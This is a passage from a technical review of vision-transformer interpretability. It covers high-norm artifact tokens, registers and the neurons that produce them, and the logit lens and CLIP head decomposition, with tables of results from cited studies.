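If high-norm tokens arise because any patch can collect information from the whole image, restricting attention should change them. Baxevanakis and colleagues also ran their tests on Swin, which limits attention to small windows, and on the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). PVT shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, as a CNN does, using convolutions over overlapping patches. It also puts a 3×3 convolution inside each MLP.

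High-norm tokens have also been found in Swin and PVT models with fewer than 90 million parameters, but they hold different information from those in plain ViTs. In Swin-S, they cluster on meaningful parts of the image, reconstruct pixels slightly better than normal tokens, and are only two points better for classification. In PVT-b2, they are worse for classification, and the patches they fall on are no more similar to their neighbours than other patches are. Reusing redundant patches for global information therefore seems to be a property of plain ViTs, not of transformers in general.

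PVT-b2's perfect score for position should be interpreted more cautiously. The researchers attribute it to the convolutions, which preserve spatial information. But the model's final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If the highest norm nearly always falls on the same position, a probe can score 100% by predicting that position every time, without using any information in the token. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers narrowed the group from the top 50% to the top 2%, which is consistent with both explanations.

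Swin and PVT also differ in more than locality. They classify by averaging all their final tokens instead of using [CLS], which encourages every token to carry class information. This alone could explain why normal tokens in Swin-S already reach 74.1%.

High-norm tokens can also form in models without attention. *Mamba-R* (2024) found them in image backgrounds in Vision Mamba, which passes information along a sequence of patches instead. Averaging only the 5% of tokens with the highest norms gave 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.1 points less than averaging all of them. Like a plain ViT, Vision Mamba can carry information across the whole image within one layer.

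No study seems to have focused on high-norm positions in CNNs. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) has the closest comparison. It lists three ResNets as free of them, one trained with labels, one with captions and one with DINO's method. The corresponding ViTs trained with labels and captions had them, but the DINO ViT did not.

Shi and colleagues also compared each patch with the model's summary of the image, which is the [CLS] token in a ViT and the average over positions in a ResNet. The most similar patch fell inside a box around the object in 68.4% of images for the supervised ResNet, 42.7% for the supervised ViT and 45.3% for DINO's ViT. DINO's score is also low, so background patches can take on the content of the whole image without acquiring a high norm. The researchers regard high norms as a late symptom of this broader tendency, which they call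 lazy aggregation.

One experiment tested the role of long-range attention by training a small ViT with attention restricted to windows in every layer. The share of images in which the most similar patch lay inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, while classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports the idea that global attention lets background patches absorb information about the object, but the experiment did not measure norms.

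A convolution can move information only a few positions at a time, which may be why a background position in a ResNet does not become a summary of the image. In a ViT, by contrast, a patch token may no longer describe its patch at all. Plotting the norms of a model's tokens is a quick first check for this, but it would not flag DINO's ViT.

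## What creates high-norm tokens, and how registers remove them

Darcet and colleagues removed high-norm tokens from the image patches by giving the model extra tokens to use instead. These tokens, called registers, are a few learned vectors added to the list of tokens right after the patch embedding. They don't correspond to any patch. They exchange information with all the other tokens in every layer, as the [CLS] token does, but the model discards them at the end. The training objective doesn't specify what a register should hold. The Memory Transformer, a translation model from 2020, already had extra tokens of this kind.

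### Training with registers

The researchers trained three ViTs from scratch, each once without registers and once with four. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three models. In DINOv2, the high norms appeared only on the registers.

Each cell in the table below gives the result without registers, then the result with them. The first three tests use a simple model trained on top of the frozen ViT. The last gives the percentage of images in which LOST, the algorithm that finds objects without labels, located an object correctly.

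| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k, higher is better) | Depth error (NYUd, lower is better) | LOST on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Registers hardly affect classification, but they greatly improve object discovery with LOST in two of the three models. LOST links patches that have similar features, starts from the patch with the fewest links, and adds patches that resemble it. This works if objects cover less of the image than the background does. A high-norm token in an empty sky can make it fail, because the token may resemble so few other patches that LOST starts there instead of on the object. Even with registers, DINOv2 scores below the original DINO's 61.9.

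Adding registers made OpenCLIP slightly worse at object discovery with LOST. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the model's value vectors, and found that the artifacts appear in its keys and queries but not in its values. The value matrix apparently cancels whatever makes these tokens unusual, so the vectors LOST used had no artifacts even without registers.

One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. In tests with up to 16 registers, ImageNet accuracy kept improving as more were added, while segmentation and depth estimation seemed to have an optimal number. The researchers settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

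In their 2026 reproduction, Baxevanakis and colleagues compared Meta's published DINOv2 models, and the versions with registers classified ImageNet slightly better at every size:

| DINOv2 version | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without registers | 81.15% | 84.33% | 86.12% | 86.90% |
| With registers | 81.65% | 84.71% | 86.80% | 87.29% |

The small and base models had no high-norm tokens, yet they improved about as much as the giant one, so removing such tokens is not a good explanation for these gains. Extra tokens may help for some other reason, or the separately trained models may differ by chance.

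In the reproduction, the researchers also added the registers to a classifier that already used [CLS] and the average patch. Accuracy changed by −0.16, −0.15 and +0.12 points in the small, base and large models, so the registers' global information seems largely redundant for classification.

Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, found high-norm tokens in the small DeiT-III too, where registers only partly alleviated them.

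### The neurons behind the high norms

Training with registers moves the high norms but doesn't show what produces them. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues looked for the cause by running 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and recording the largest patch norm after every attention step and MLP. The norm jumped at the layer 6 MLP, and [CLS] began to attend heavily to single patches right afterwards. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at the layer 17 MLP.

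An MLP's output at a token is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_n a_n w_n ,$$

plus a constant, where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. A few neurons can make a token very long if their activations are large and their vectors point in similar directions. In layer 6, fewer than ten of the 3,072 neurons had consistently large activations on the most extreme patch. When the researchers drew the activations of these neurons across the image, they matched the positions of all the high-norm patches almost perfectly.

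Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and find them automatically in three steps:

1. Run the model on $M$ images and, in each image $I_i$, mark the set $O_i$ of patches whose norm exceeds a cutoff (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For each neuron $n$ in each layer $\ell$ up to a chosen one, average the activation over the marked patches in each image, then over the images:

$$\bar a_{\ell,n}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p).$$

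3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 8 and 6 on the two marked patches of one image, and 9 on the only marked patch of another. Its score is the average of the two image means, (7 + 9)/2 = 8. If another neuron has an activation of 10 on both marked patches of the first image because they show grass, but 0 on the marked patch of the second, its score is 5.

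For OpenCLIP, the researchers searched the layers up to 5 and kept ten of the model's 36,864 neurons. They could stop before layer 6 because editing the early register neurons also changes the later ones, including those in layer 6. For DINOv2-L, they searched up to layer 17 and kept 45 neurons.

The score only produces a list of candidate neurons. It does not subtract a neuron's activation on ordinary patches, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere would also rank high.

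### Moving the high norms

Evidence that these neurons cause the high norms comes from an intervention by Jiang and colleagues. They took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a patch they chose, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. If a neuron's activations on four patches were 0, 7, 1 and 0, and they chose the last patch, the new activations would be 0, 0, 0 and 7.

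The chosen patch then acquired a high norm and drew heavy attention from [CLS], while the original high-norm patches became ordinary. The method worked on randomly chosen patches in both models, and the researchers could arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

Two controls on OpenCLIP make the result much more convincing. Applying the same intervention to an equal number of random neurons in each layer did not move the high norms, and neither did giving random neurons the large activations of the register neurons. A large activation is therefore not enough, and the vectors that the register neurons write must matter. Unlike those of random neurons, these vectors have unusually large values in certain entries, such as 408 and 579. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations always occupy the same few entries of a token.

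The intervention also destroys local information at the chosen patch. Moving the high norms onto text added to an image to fool CLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same effect as painting over the text.

### Neurons that do not describe the image

The methods that worked on InceptionV1 would probably give a misleading account of a register neuron. A researcher who collected the patches that activate it most strongly would see sky, walls and other plain surfaces, and might label it a detector of flat background. That label would roughly predict when the neuron is active, but not what it does. Forcing the neuron to be active on a patch of fur turns that patch into a high-norm token, as it would any other patch. If the neuron signalled flat background to later layers, the same intervention should make the model treat the fur as background.

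Jiang and colleagues describe these neurons' role as independent of the image, and say that correlating activations with image features cannot reveal it. They are right about the neurons' effect, but the activations do depend on the image. Otherwise, the high norms would always fall on the same patches.

To test whether the model needs this effect, the researchers set the register neurons to zero everywhere. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, which measures how well the model matches images to written class names without further training, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

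They then took a token that held the moved high norms, averaged its keys and values over 1,000 images for each attention head, and added the averages back as a fixed pair that every token could attend to. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no layer had high norms. At least for zero-shot classification, then, OpenCLIP needs an extra key and value to attend to, but they can be the same for every image. This is the best evidence so far for Sun and colleagues' view that high-norm tokens work as fixed biases, because it comes from a model that never had registers and keeps its full accuracy.

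This is one of the clearest causal accounts of a mechanism in a ViT. It traces the mechanism to single neurons, and the researchers could check its predictions by editing the model. The account is incomplete because Jiang and colleagues did not study how attention layers or position embeddings contribute. It remains unclear what makes a register neuron active on one plain patch and not on the next, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still call the underlying cause of the high norms an open question.

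### Registers for models that are already trained

If the high norms can move to any patch, they can also move out of the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues add one extra token, filled with zeros, and copy the register neurons' activations to it. They call this a test-time register because it requires no training. The following results are for DINOv2-L:

| Test | No registers | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
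|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (NYUd) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| LOST on VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| LOST on COCO 20k | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The test-time register gives nearly all the benefit of retraining. In OpenCLIP, it left zero-shot accuracy unchanged. Like trained registers, it did almost nothing for LOST (30.8 to 30.9 on VOC 2007).

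Adding more test-time registers makes little difference. With five instead of one, their contribution to the other tokens in the last attention layer had a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the original contribution, where 1 means the same direction. Merging the four trained registers into a single token, by keeping the largest value of each entry, gave a similarity of 0.834. Trained registers therefore seem to have mostly the same effect as one large token, plus some effect that the merged token does not reproduce.

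Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, present a third method, which needs little training and no labels. Like Ro and colleagues, they observe that artifacts do not move with the image when it shifts. A frozen teacher copy of the model processes ten versions of each image, most of them shifted or flipped at random. The researchers realign the patch features with the original image and average them, which removes most of the artifacts. A student copy with 16 registers then learns to produce the averaged features in a single pass. Training updates only the student's registers, position embeddings, patch embedding and last attention layer.

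For OpenAI's CLIP, the student averaged 41.9 across eight tests of segmenting images by written category names. The unmodified value features averaged 32.2, and the best other methods, which mostly change the last layer's attention, averaged about 40. For DINOv2, the segmentation score on ADE20k improved from 47.8 to 48.7.

Chen and colleagues also found that artifacts had higher norms than the surrounding patches in DINOv2 but generally lower norms in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, a result that complicates the other two methods. Jiang and colleagues did find high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, so the two papers may have measured norms at different points in the network or counted different tokens as artifacts. Either way, a search that starts from a norm cutoff cannot find the neurons behind a low-norm artifact, while averaging over shifted images doesn't depend on the norm.

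### Whether registers do the same job as high-norm patches

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens of DINOv2 to see what a register takes over. In identifying aircraft models, the classifier reached 73.3% accuracy using a high-norm patch from the version without registers, and 71.1% using the register from a version with one register. Ordinary patches kept the same local detail with or without registers. This suggests that the register simply takes over the role of the high-norm patches.

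Varma, Rufail and colleagues dispute this in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (October 2026). They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the registers of one DINOv2 model and the high-norm patches of another. They reported that the register features mostly corresponded to objects and other high-level concepts, and the patch features to texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the cosine similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm patches.

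There are good reasons to doubt that this shows a difference between registers and true high-norm tokens. The experiment used layer 8 of DINOv2-small, which has no separate high-norm group, so the "high-norm" patches were just the 2.37% of ordinary patches with the largest norms. It would be unsurprising if these encoded texture and removing them did little damage. Removing the five least active register features also did almost as much damage (47%), so the effect can't depend much on what those features represent. The autoencoder may also be partly responsible, since its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original tokens.

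A second experiment from the same paper is more interesting because it doesn't use the autoencoder. Replacing one of the four registers with its average barely changed the representations, but replacing two cut their similarity to the originals by about half, and spots resembling high-norm tokens reappeared in the attention maps. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' test, in which replacing every register with its average reduced ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points. However, that test measured accuracy rather than similarity, and it made the replacement at every layer. Measuring both accuracy and similarity after the same edit would show whether the results actually conflict.

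### Smoother maps and faithfulness

Registers make attention maps look much cleaner. But registers have no position in the image, so the maps omit them no matter how much attention they receive. How accurately a cleaner map reflects what produced the output therefore depends on how much of the output comes from the patches.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split the last attention layer's result for [CLS] into two sums,

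$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_iv_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_jv_j ,$$

with attention weights $a$ and value vectors $v$. The map shows only the weights in the first sum. In the small and base DINOv2 models, [CLS] attends mainly to patches. In the large and giant ones, it attends more to registers, although the split varies a lot between images in the giant model.

The researchers then blocked attention to one group at a time and used CKA to measure how well the remaining result preserved the similarities between images in the full result. For the two smaller models, the patches alone gave a nearly perfect match. That match broke down as the models grew, and in the giant model the registers alone gave a closer match than the patches. In one example with a clean-looking map, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the full attention result, which means the two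 were nearly at right angles, though not every image is this extreme.

Lappe and Giese's comparison doesn't show that the registers determine the giant model's answer, because it leaves out the skip connection, which also carries the earlier state of [CLS] forward. Class information can reach [CLS] by other paths, which may be why Sun and colleagues could average the registers with so little loss of accuracy. In the giant DINOv2 *without* registers, the skip connection contributes most of the final [CLS] token, and the last layer makes only small corrections. A last-layer map of the giant model is therefore a poor explanation with or without registers, but without them the reader can at least see from the bright spots that something is wrong.

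The maps do not always improve, even as outlines of objects. Jiang and colleagues turned DINOv2-L's last-layer attention into object masks and scored their overlap with the true masks. The score was 38.3 without registers, 38.9 with a test-time register and 33.9 with trained registers. However, trained registers raised the share of correctly classified pixels from 87.6% to 91.4%.

Shi and colleagues attribute high norms to lazy aggregation, the tendency to summarise the image in background patches. In their tests, registers removed the high norms but did not reduce this tendency. With registers, the patch most similar to [CLS] fell inside the box around the object slightly less often (in 41.5% of images instead of 42.7% for a supervised ViT, and 37.6% instead of 39.8% for OpenCLIP). In a ViT-B/16 they trained themselves, this share stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training. High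 norms appear only after a third of training in DINOv2-g, so lazy aggregation may well come first, although these are different models.

Shi and colleagues also masked input patches. Masking the half most similar to [CLS] did not reduce accuracy, and masking high-similarity patches sometimes raised it by as much as 1.2 points. When they masked the least similar 70%, accuracy collapsed. The pixels that the classification depends on are therefore mostly in patches whose final tokens are unlike [CLS], so a similarity map would highlight the wrong patches.

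Their own remedy changes how the model forms its summary. It smooths each patch's vector across its entries, then computes each entry of the [CLS] token by averaging only the patches whose values changed least. They report that this also removes the high norms and improves results on 12 benchmarks. It is less clear why this works, since the order of a token's entries means nothing before training. The model presumably learns to arrange them in a way that suits the smoothing. Lappe and Giese would rather drop registers, keep [CLS] out of the hidden layers, and regularise the patch tokens directly.

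Before interpreting a last-layer attention map, a researcher can sum the attention from [CLS] to the registers and compare the size of the patches' contribution with that of the skip connection. The map will usually pass these checks for DINOv2-small and base. For the giant model, patching or blocking tokens in earlier layers better shows which parts of the image mattered.

### Registers in current models

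Many developers now include registers by default. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, uses four in every model size and gives them their own rotary position encoding. Its developers found that if only the patches have rotary encoding, registers match patches at some positions better than at others. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that high-norm tokens appeared in large-scale CLIP training, and that registers improved results by 0.8% on a video benchmark and 0.3% on images.

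Others add registers to a finished model and continue training. A robot controller described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) has eight registers in the image network for each camera. It also has attention sinks in its transformer layers, each with a learned value that a head receives when it attends to nothing else. After these additions, the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers, and the developers used the maps to diagnose failures. They added several kinds of extra token at once and chose how many to use "fairly arbitrarily", so the improvement can't be attributed to registers alone.

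Some designs remove the need for a sink instead. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists changes to the softmax that let a head output exactly zero, gates that switch off a head's output, and learned attention biases like the constant that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy.

A few recent models use the registers' contents instead of discarding them. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) processes several images of a scene together and gives each image its own registers, which pass global information between images. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) takes registers from frozen vision models and uses them to guide an image generator. Anyone tracing how such models work has to include the registers in the circuit, even though they correspond to no part of the image.

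## Reading intermediate layers through the output layer

To classify an image, a ViT multiplies its final [CLS] token by a learned matrix with one row for each class. Tokens have the same number of entries in every layer, so a researcher can multiply any token by this matrix to see which classes score highest. This method, the logit lens, comes from work on language models. It needs no further training and, unlike an attention map, describes a token in terms of the model's classes.

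### The logit lens in language models

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. It multiplies its final state $h^{(L)}$ by a matrix $U$ with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state after an earlier layer $\ell$.

The residual stream gives this a clear meaning. The final state is $h^{(\ell)}$ plus everything that later layers add to it. If $u^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds, then, ignoring the last normalisation,

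$$U h^{(L)}=U h^{(\ell)}+\sum_{k>\ell}U u^{(k)} .$$

The lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 3 after layer 6, and the later layers add 4 to "cat" and 1 to "dog". The lens shows "dog" at layer 6, but the model's final prediction is "cat".

### Class scores for every patch

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, adapted the lens to ViTs. They multiply the state $x_i^{b}$ of token $i$ after block $b$ by the class matrix $E$ to get a score for every class. Training applies $E$ only to the final [CLS] token, so patch tokens may not give sensible scores.

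To measure whether it does, they rank the classes by score and find the place of the correct one. With $|C|$ classes, and counting ranks from 0, a token's class identifiability is

$$r=1-\frac{\text{rank}}{|C|} .$$

A token that ranks the correct class first scores 1. If ten of 1,000 classes come before the correct class, the correct class has rank 10 and the token scores 0.99. The scale is generous, since random rankings average about 0.5. The researchers therefore also report the percentage of tokens that rank the correct class first, which would be 0.1% by chance.

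They tested seven ViTs on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using five images per class. In ViT-B/32, which has only 49 patches, 60.7% of the final image tokens ranked the correct class first. The deeper ViT-L/16 reached 72.6%. The lowest figure, 52.1%, came from a ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using [CLS]. Although this model's classifier uses every patch token, only their average has to give the correct class.

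In 95.6% of images, at least one of ViT-B/32's image tokens ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 81.7% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the tokens of misclassified images still contain information about the correct class. That is probably true, but only one of an image's 49 tokens has to be right for the image to count, and the scores alone don't show which token to trust.

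To find out where the class information comes from, the researchers then set the attention between different image tokens to zero. The share of image tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, about chance. Cutting the attention from image tokens to [CLS] had no effect. Image tokens therefore get their class information from one another, without needing [CLS]. However, the first intervention is drastic, and a network that has never run without this attention may fail for other reasons too.

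Tokens on the object identified the class earlier than those on the background, but by the last block many background tokens did so as well. To see how much the two groups depend on each other, Vilas and colleagues removed one group from the input and measured the other:

| Tokens measured | Whole image | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| On the background | 56.2% | 38.7% |

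Background tokens thus often rank the correct class first even when the object is missing. The class matrix apparently encodes typical surroundings as well as objects, so water, for example, may count towards "boat". The drop from 56.2% to 38.7% suggests that background tokens also take in information from the object, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that background patches come to summarise the image.

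The lens can still outline objects well. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph applied it to a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The patches on the cat scored highest for cat and those on the toilet for toilet, although the ViT had learned only to name one class per image. The model's top prediction was a dog just before the ninth block and a cat before the tenth. These are single examples, and the high rate for background tokens shows that these maps don't always follow the object's edges.

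### How attention and MLPs build the class

The same projection works on weights. Each MLP neuron writes a fixed vector $w_n$ to the residual stream, so $Ew_n$ shows which classes' scores the neuron raises or lowers, and computing it requires no image. For one such vector in layer 11 of ViT-B/32, the highest-scoring classes are racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. For another, they are rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard and holster. Vilas and colleagues also applied the projection to the output matrices of the attention layers.

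Some vectors in late MLP layers matched single classes more closely than any in the attention layers. Attention layers made weaker updates, but made them earlier and in more tokens. The researchers checked this on real images by taking the five most active vectors for each token and testing whether any of them had the correct class among its top five classes. In the early blocks, this happened more often in attention layers than in MLPs.

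The MLPs' influence on the tokens' predictions peaked in about the second-to-last block, because the [CLS] token last gathers information from the patches in the final attention step, before the last MLP. Anything the last MLP writes to a patch token therefore cannot affect the answer. In the ViT that averages its patches, it can, and the MLPs' influence was greatest in the last block.

In every model except the averaging one, the second-to-last MLPs also used matching vectors more often on images that the model classified correctly. This is only a correlation, since an image that is easy for other reasons could produce both the matching vectors and the right answer.

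### Projection compared with linear probes

A linear probe also looks for class information in an intermediate token, but it learns its own matrix from labelled examples, so it can find information in directions that the model's classifier doesn't use. If a layer encodes "dog" along a direction that no later layer uses, a probe may detect dogs perfectly even though that direction doesn't affect the model's output.

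Vilas and colleagues trained probes for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, with ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the projection did. But when the researchers removed image tokens in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict how much the model relied on each token. A ranking based on the projection predicted this much better, and the model kept its accuracy after up to 60% of the image tokens were removed, starting with the lowest-ranked.

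The projection-based ranking projected [CLS] onto the class matrix and then used gradients to estimate how much extra attention to each patch would help the correct class, while the probe scores measured only what each patch token contained. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the projection, and some of its advantage may come from the gradients. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, which also uses gradients, did slightly better than the projection-based ranking in the same removal tests.

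### The counterpart in a CNN

A CNN's output matrix works only with the last stage's output, because the number of channels changes between stages. In ResNet-50, the four stages produce 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The output matrix has 2,048 columns, so it cannot multiply a 512-dimensional vector from the second stage.

In the last stage, the operation has long been in use as class activation mapping. ResNet-50 ends with a grid of 7×7 positions, averages the vectors $f(x)$ over the $N=49$ positions, and multiplies the average by the class weights $w_c$. Both steps are linear, so their order doesn't matter:

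$$w_c\cdot\frac1N\sum_x f(x)=\frac1N\sum_x w_c\cdot f(x) .$$

The values of $w_c\cdot f(x)$ at all positions form a map for class $c$. If a grid had four positions with values of 8, 4, 0 and 0, the class score would be their average, 3, plus a constant, and the first position would contribute two thirds of that average. Grad-CAM, the method tested earlier on both architectures, extends the idea to other layers by using gradients in place of the class weights.

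The CNN's map divides up the actual class score, but it exists for only one stage. The ViT's lens works in every layer. In a ViT that classifies from [CLS], however, the scores of the final patch tokens don't contribute to the class score, so a patch can score highly for "dog" even if [CLS] never used information from it. ViTs that average their final patch tokens are closer to the CNN, because each of those tokens contributes directly to the class score.

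### When the lens misleads

The lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents a class in the same direction as the final layer. Suppose layer 3 represents dogs along some direction $u$, and a neuron in layer 9 detects $u$ and writes the vector that the classifier associates with "dog". If $u$ is orthogonal to every row of the class matrix, the lens shows no sign of the dog until layer 9, even though layer 3 already represents it. The lens can also indicate a class that the layer doesn't represent, because some class always scores highest, even for a meaningless vector.

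In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that this problem occurs in language models. The logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, Belrose and colleagues considered its results hard to interpret because the same feature may be represented differently in different layers.

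Their tuned lens trains a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$, and applies the output matrix to $A_\ell h^{(\ell)}+b_\ell$. It is trained to match the model's own final prediction, so unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no labels. But because it is trained, it may pick up information that correlates with the final answer even if later layers never use that information. Joseph lists trying the tuned lens on ViTs as an open problem.

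We have some reason to trust the plain lens in a ViT's late layers. Raghu and colleagues found that each step changes the tokens relatively little, so a late state should resemble the final one. Early [CLS] states are less useful because the token starts out identical for every image and barely changes in the first half of the network, so its early scores mostly reflect that shared starting value.

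The classifier's list of classes also limits what the lens can show. Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird", but an ImageNet classifier can output only its 1,000 classes. In Joseph's examples, the lens labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel and some children as "abaya", a kind of robe. These could be the model's mistakes or the closest available labels.

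### Uses of the lens in 2026

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used the lens to study how a ViT becomes robust to damaged images. They call blurred or noisy images "adversarial", a word that usually refers to images designed to fool a model. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy images. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on blur gave little or no protection against noise, and vice versa.

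The researchers then applied the classifier to [CLS] after each layer. On damaged images, especially blurred ones, the fine-tuned models ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer than the original did. Their probability for the correct class rose above the original's in the middle to late layers. Gao and colleagues suggest the improvement may come from those layers, but say this needs further investigation.

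The result may mean that the fine-tuned model recognises blurred objects in an earlier layer, or that it recognises them in the same layer but represents them in a form closer to the classifier's usual input. Training a separate tuned lens on each model could help distinguish these explanations. Copying activations from one model's middle layers into the other would test whether those layers cause the improvement.

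In models that answer questions about images, the lens can use a vocabulary instead of a class list. These models pass image patches through a language model as extra tokens. Multiplying a patch token by the vocabulary matrix shows how strongly the model associates it with a word such as "cat", and repeating this for all patches gives a map. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that these maps often work poorly, particularly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to attention, which mixes the patches' content into the text tokens.

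Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the lens output, rewarding it when patches inside a box around a cat give a high probability to "cat" and patches outside it give a low one. The maps became much sharper, and the models also improved on tests of locating objects and of not describing objects that aren't there. But because the training rewarded sharp maps directly, a sharp map is now weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers, and the better scores on the other tests are more informative.

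### Dividing CLIP's output among heads and patches

CLIP compares an image's vector with the vectors of written descriptions instead of using a fixed class list, so the vector of any sentence can serve as a row of the class matrix. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) combines this with the additivity of the residual stream to describe what single attention heads contribute.

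CLIP's output is the final [CLS] token multiplied by a projection matrix $P$. The residual stream already splits that token among heads and MLPs, and each head's share splits further among the tokens that the head draws on. The part that comes from token $i$ through head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$c_{i,\ell,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,W^{\ell,h}z_i^{\ell-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight from [CLS], $W$ the product of the value and output matrices, and $z$ the token. Adding these vectors over all tokens gives the contribution of one head. Adding them over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one image location. The dot product of either with the vector for "a photo of a dog" measures how much it moves the image towards that description.

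Normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides the final token by its own standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record that standard deviation as the model processes an image and then treat it as a constant, which makes the rest of the computation linear.

To find out which parts of the model matter, they replaced the parts' contributions with averages over many images. Doing this to all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, for example from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L. Averaging every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but averaging the last four reduced accuracy drastically. ViT-L has 16 heads per layer, so these four layers left 64 heads to explain.

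Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head in words:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Some heads have very consistent descriptions. The top descriptions for one are "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval". Others specialise in colours, textures, places, letters or the number of objects. But many heads have no obvious theme. The first five descriptions of one include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, urban street fashion and an animal trainer. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, have one that the sentence pool does not cover, or make sense only in combination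 with other heads.

Accuracy was still 72.8% when only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express was kept and everything else was averaged. This is limited evidence for the descriptions, because each head in ViT-L passes on only 64 numbers per token, so almost any 60 independent directions within its range would reproduce most of its contribution. Stronger evidence is that the descriptions did better than random directions at every number tested, from 10 upwards.

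They also tested the labels by using them to repair a fault. The Waterbirds dataset pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, and models often go by the background. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads that they had labelled as encoding places. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Heads averaged out | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
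|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 45.6% | 37.2% |
| Place heads | 72.9% | 57.5% | 43.3% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 57.7% | 52.3% | 37.0% |

The labels help, since place heads beat random ones in all three models. But in ViT-L, random heads provide 10 of the 25 points gained.

Splitting the output into contributions from each image location gives a heatmap for any description. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known outlines, these heatmaps labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 69.2% for Chefer and colleagues' method, 65.7% for raw attention and 60.6% for rollout. The improvement over raw attention makes sense because the heatmaps include the value vectors and depend on the description. Like attention maps, though, they cannot show whether the information in a late-layer token came from elsewhere in the image.

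### Models without a text encoder

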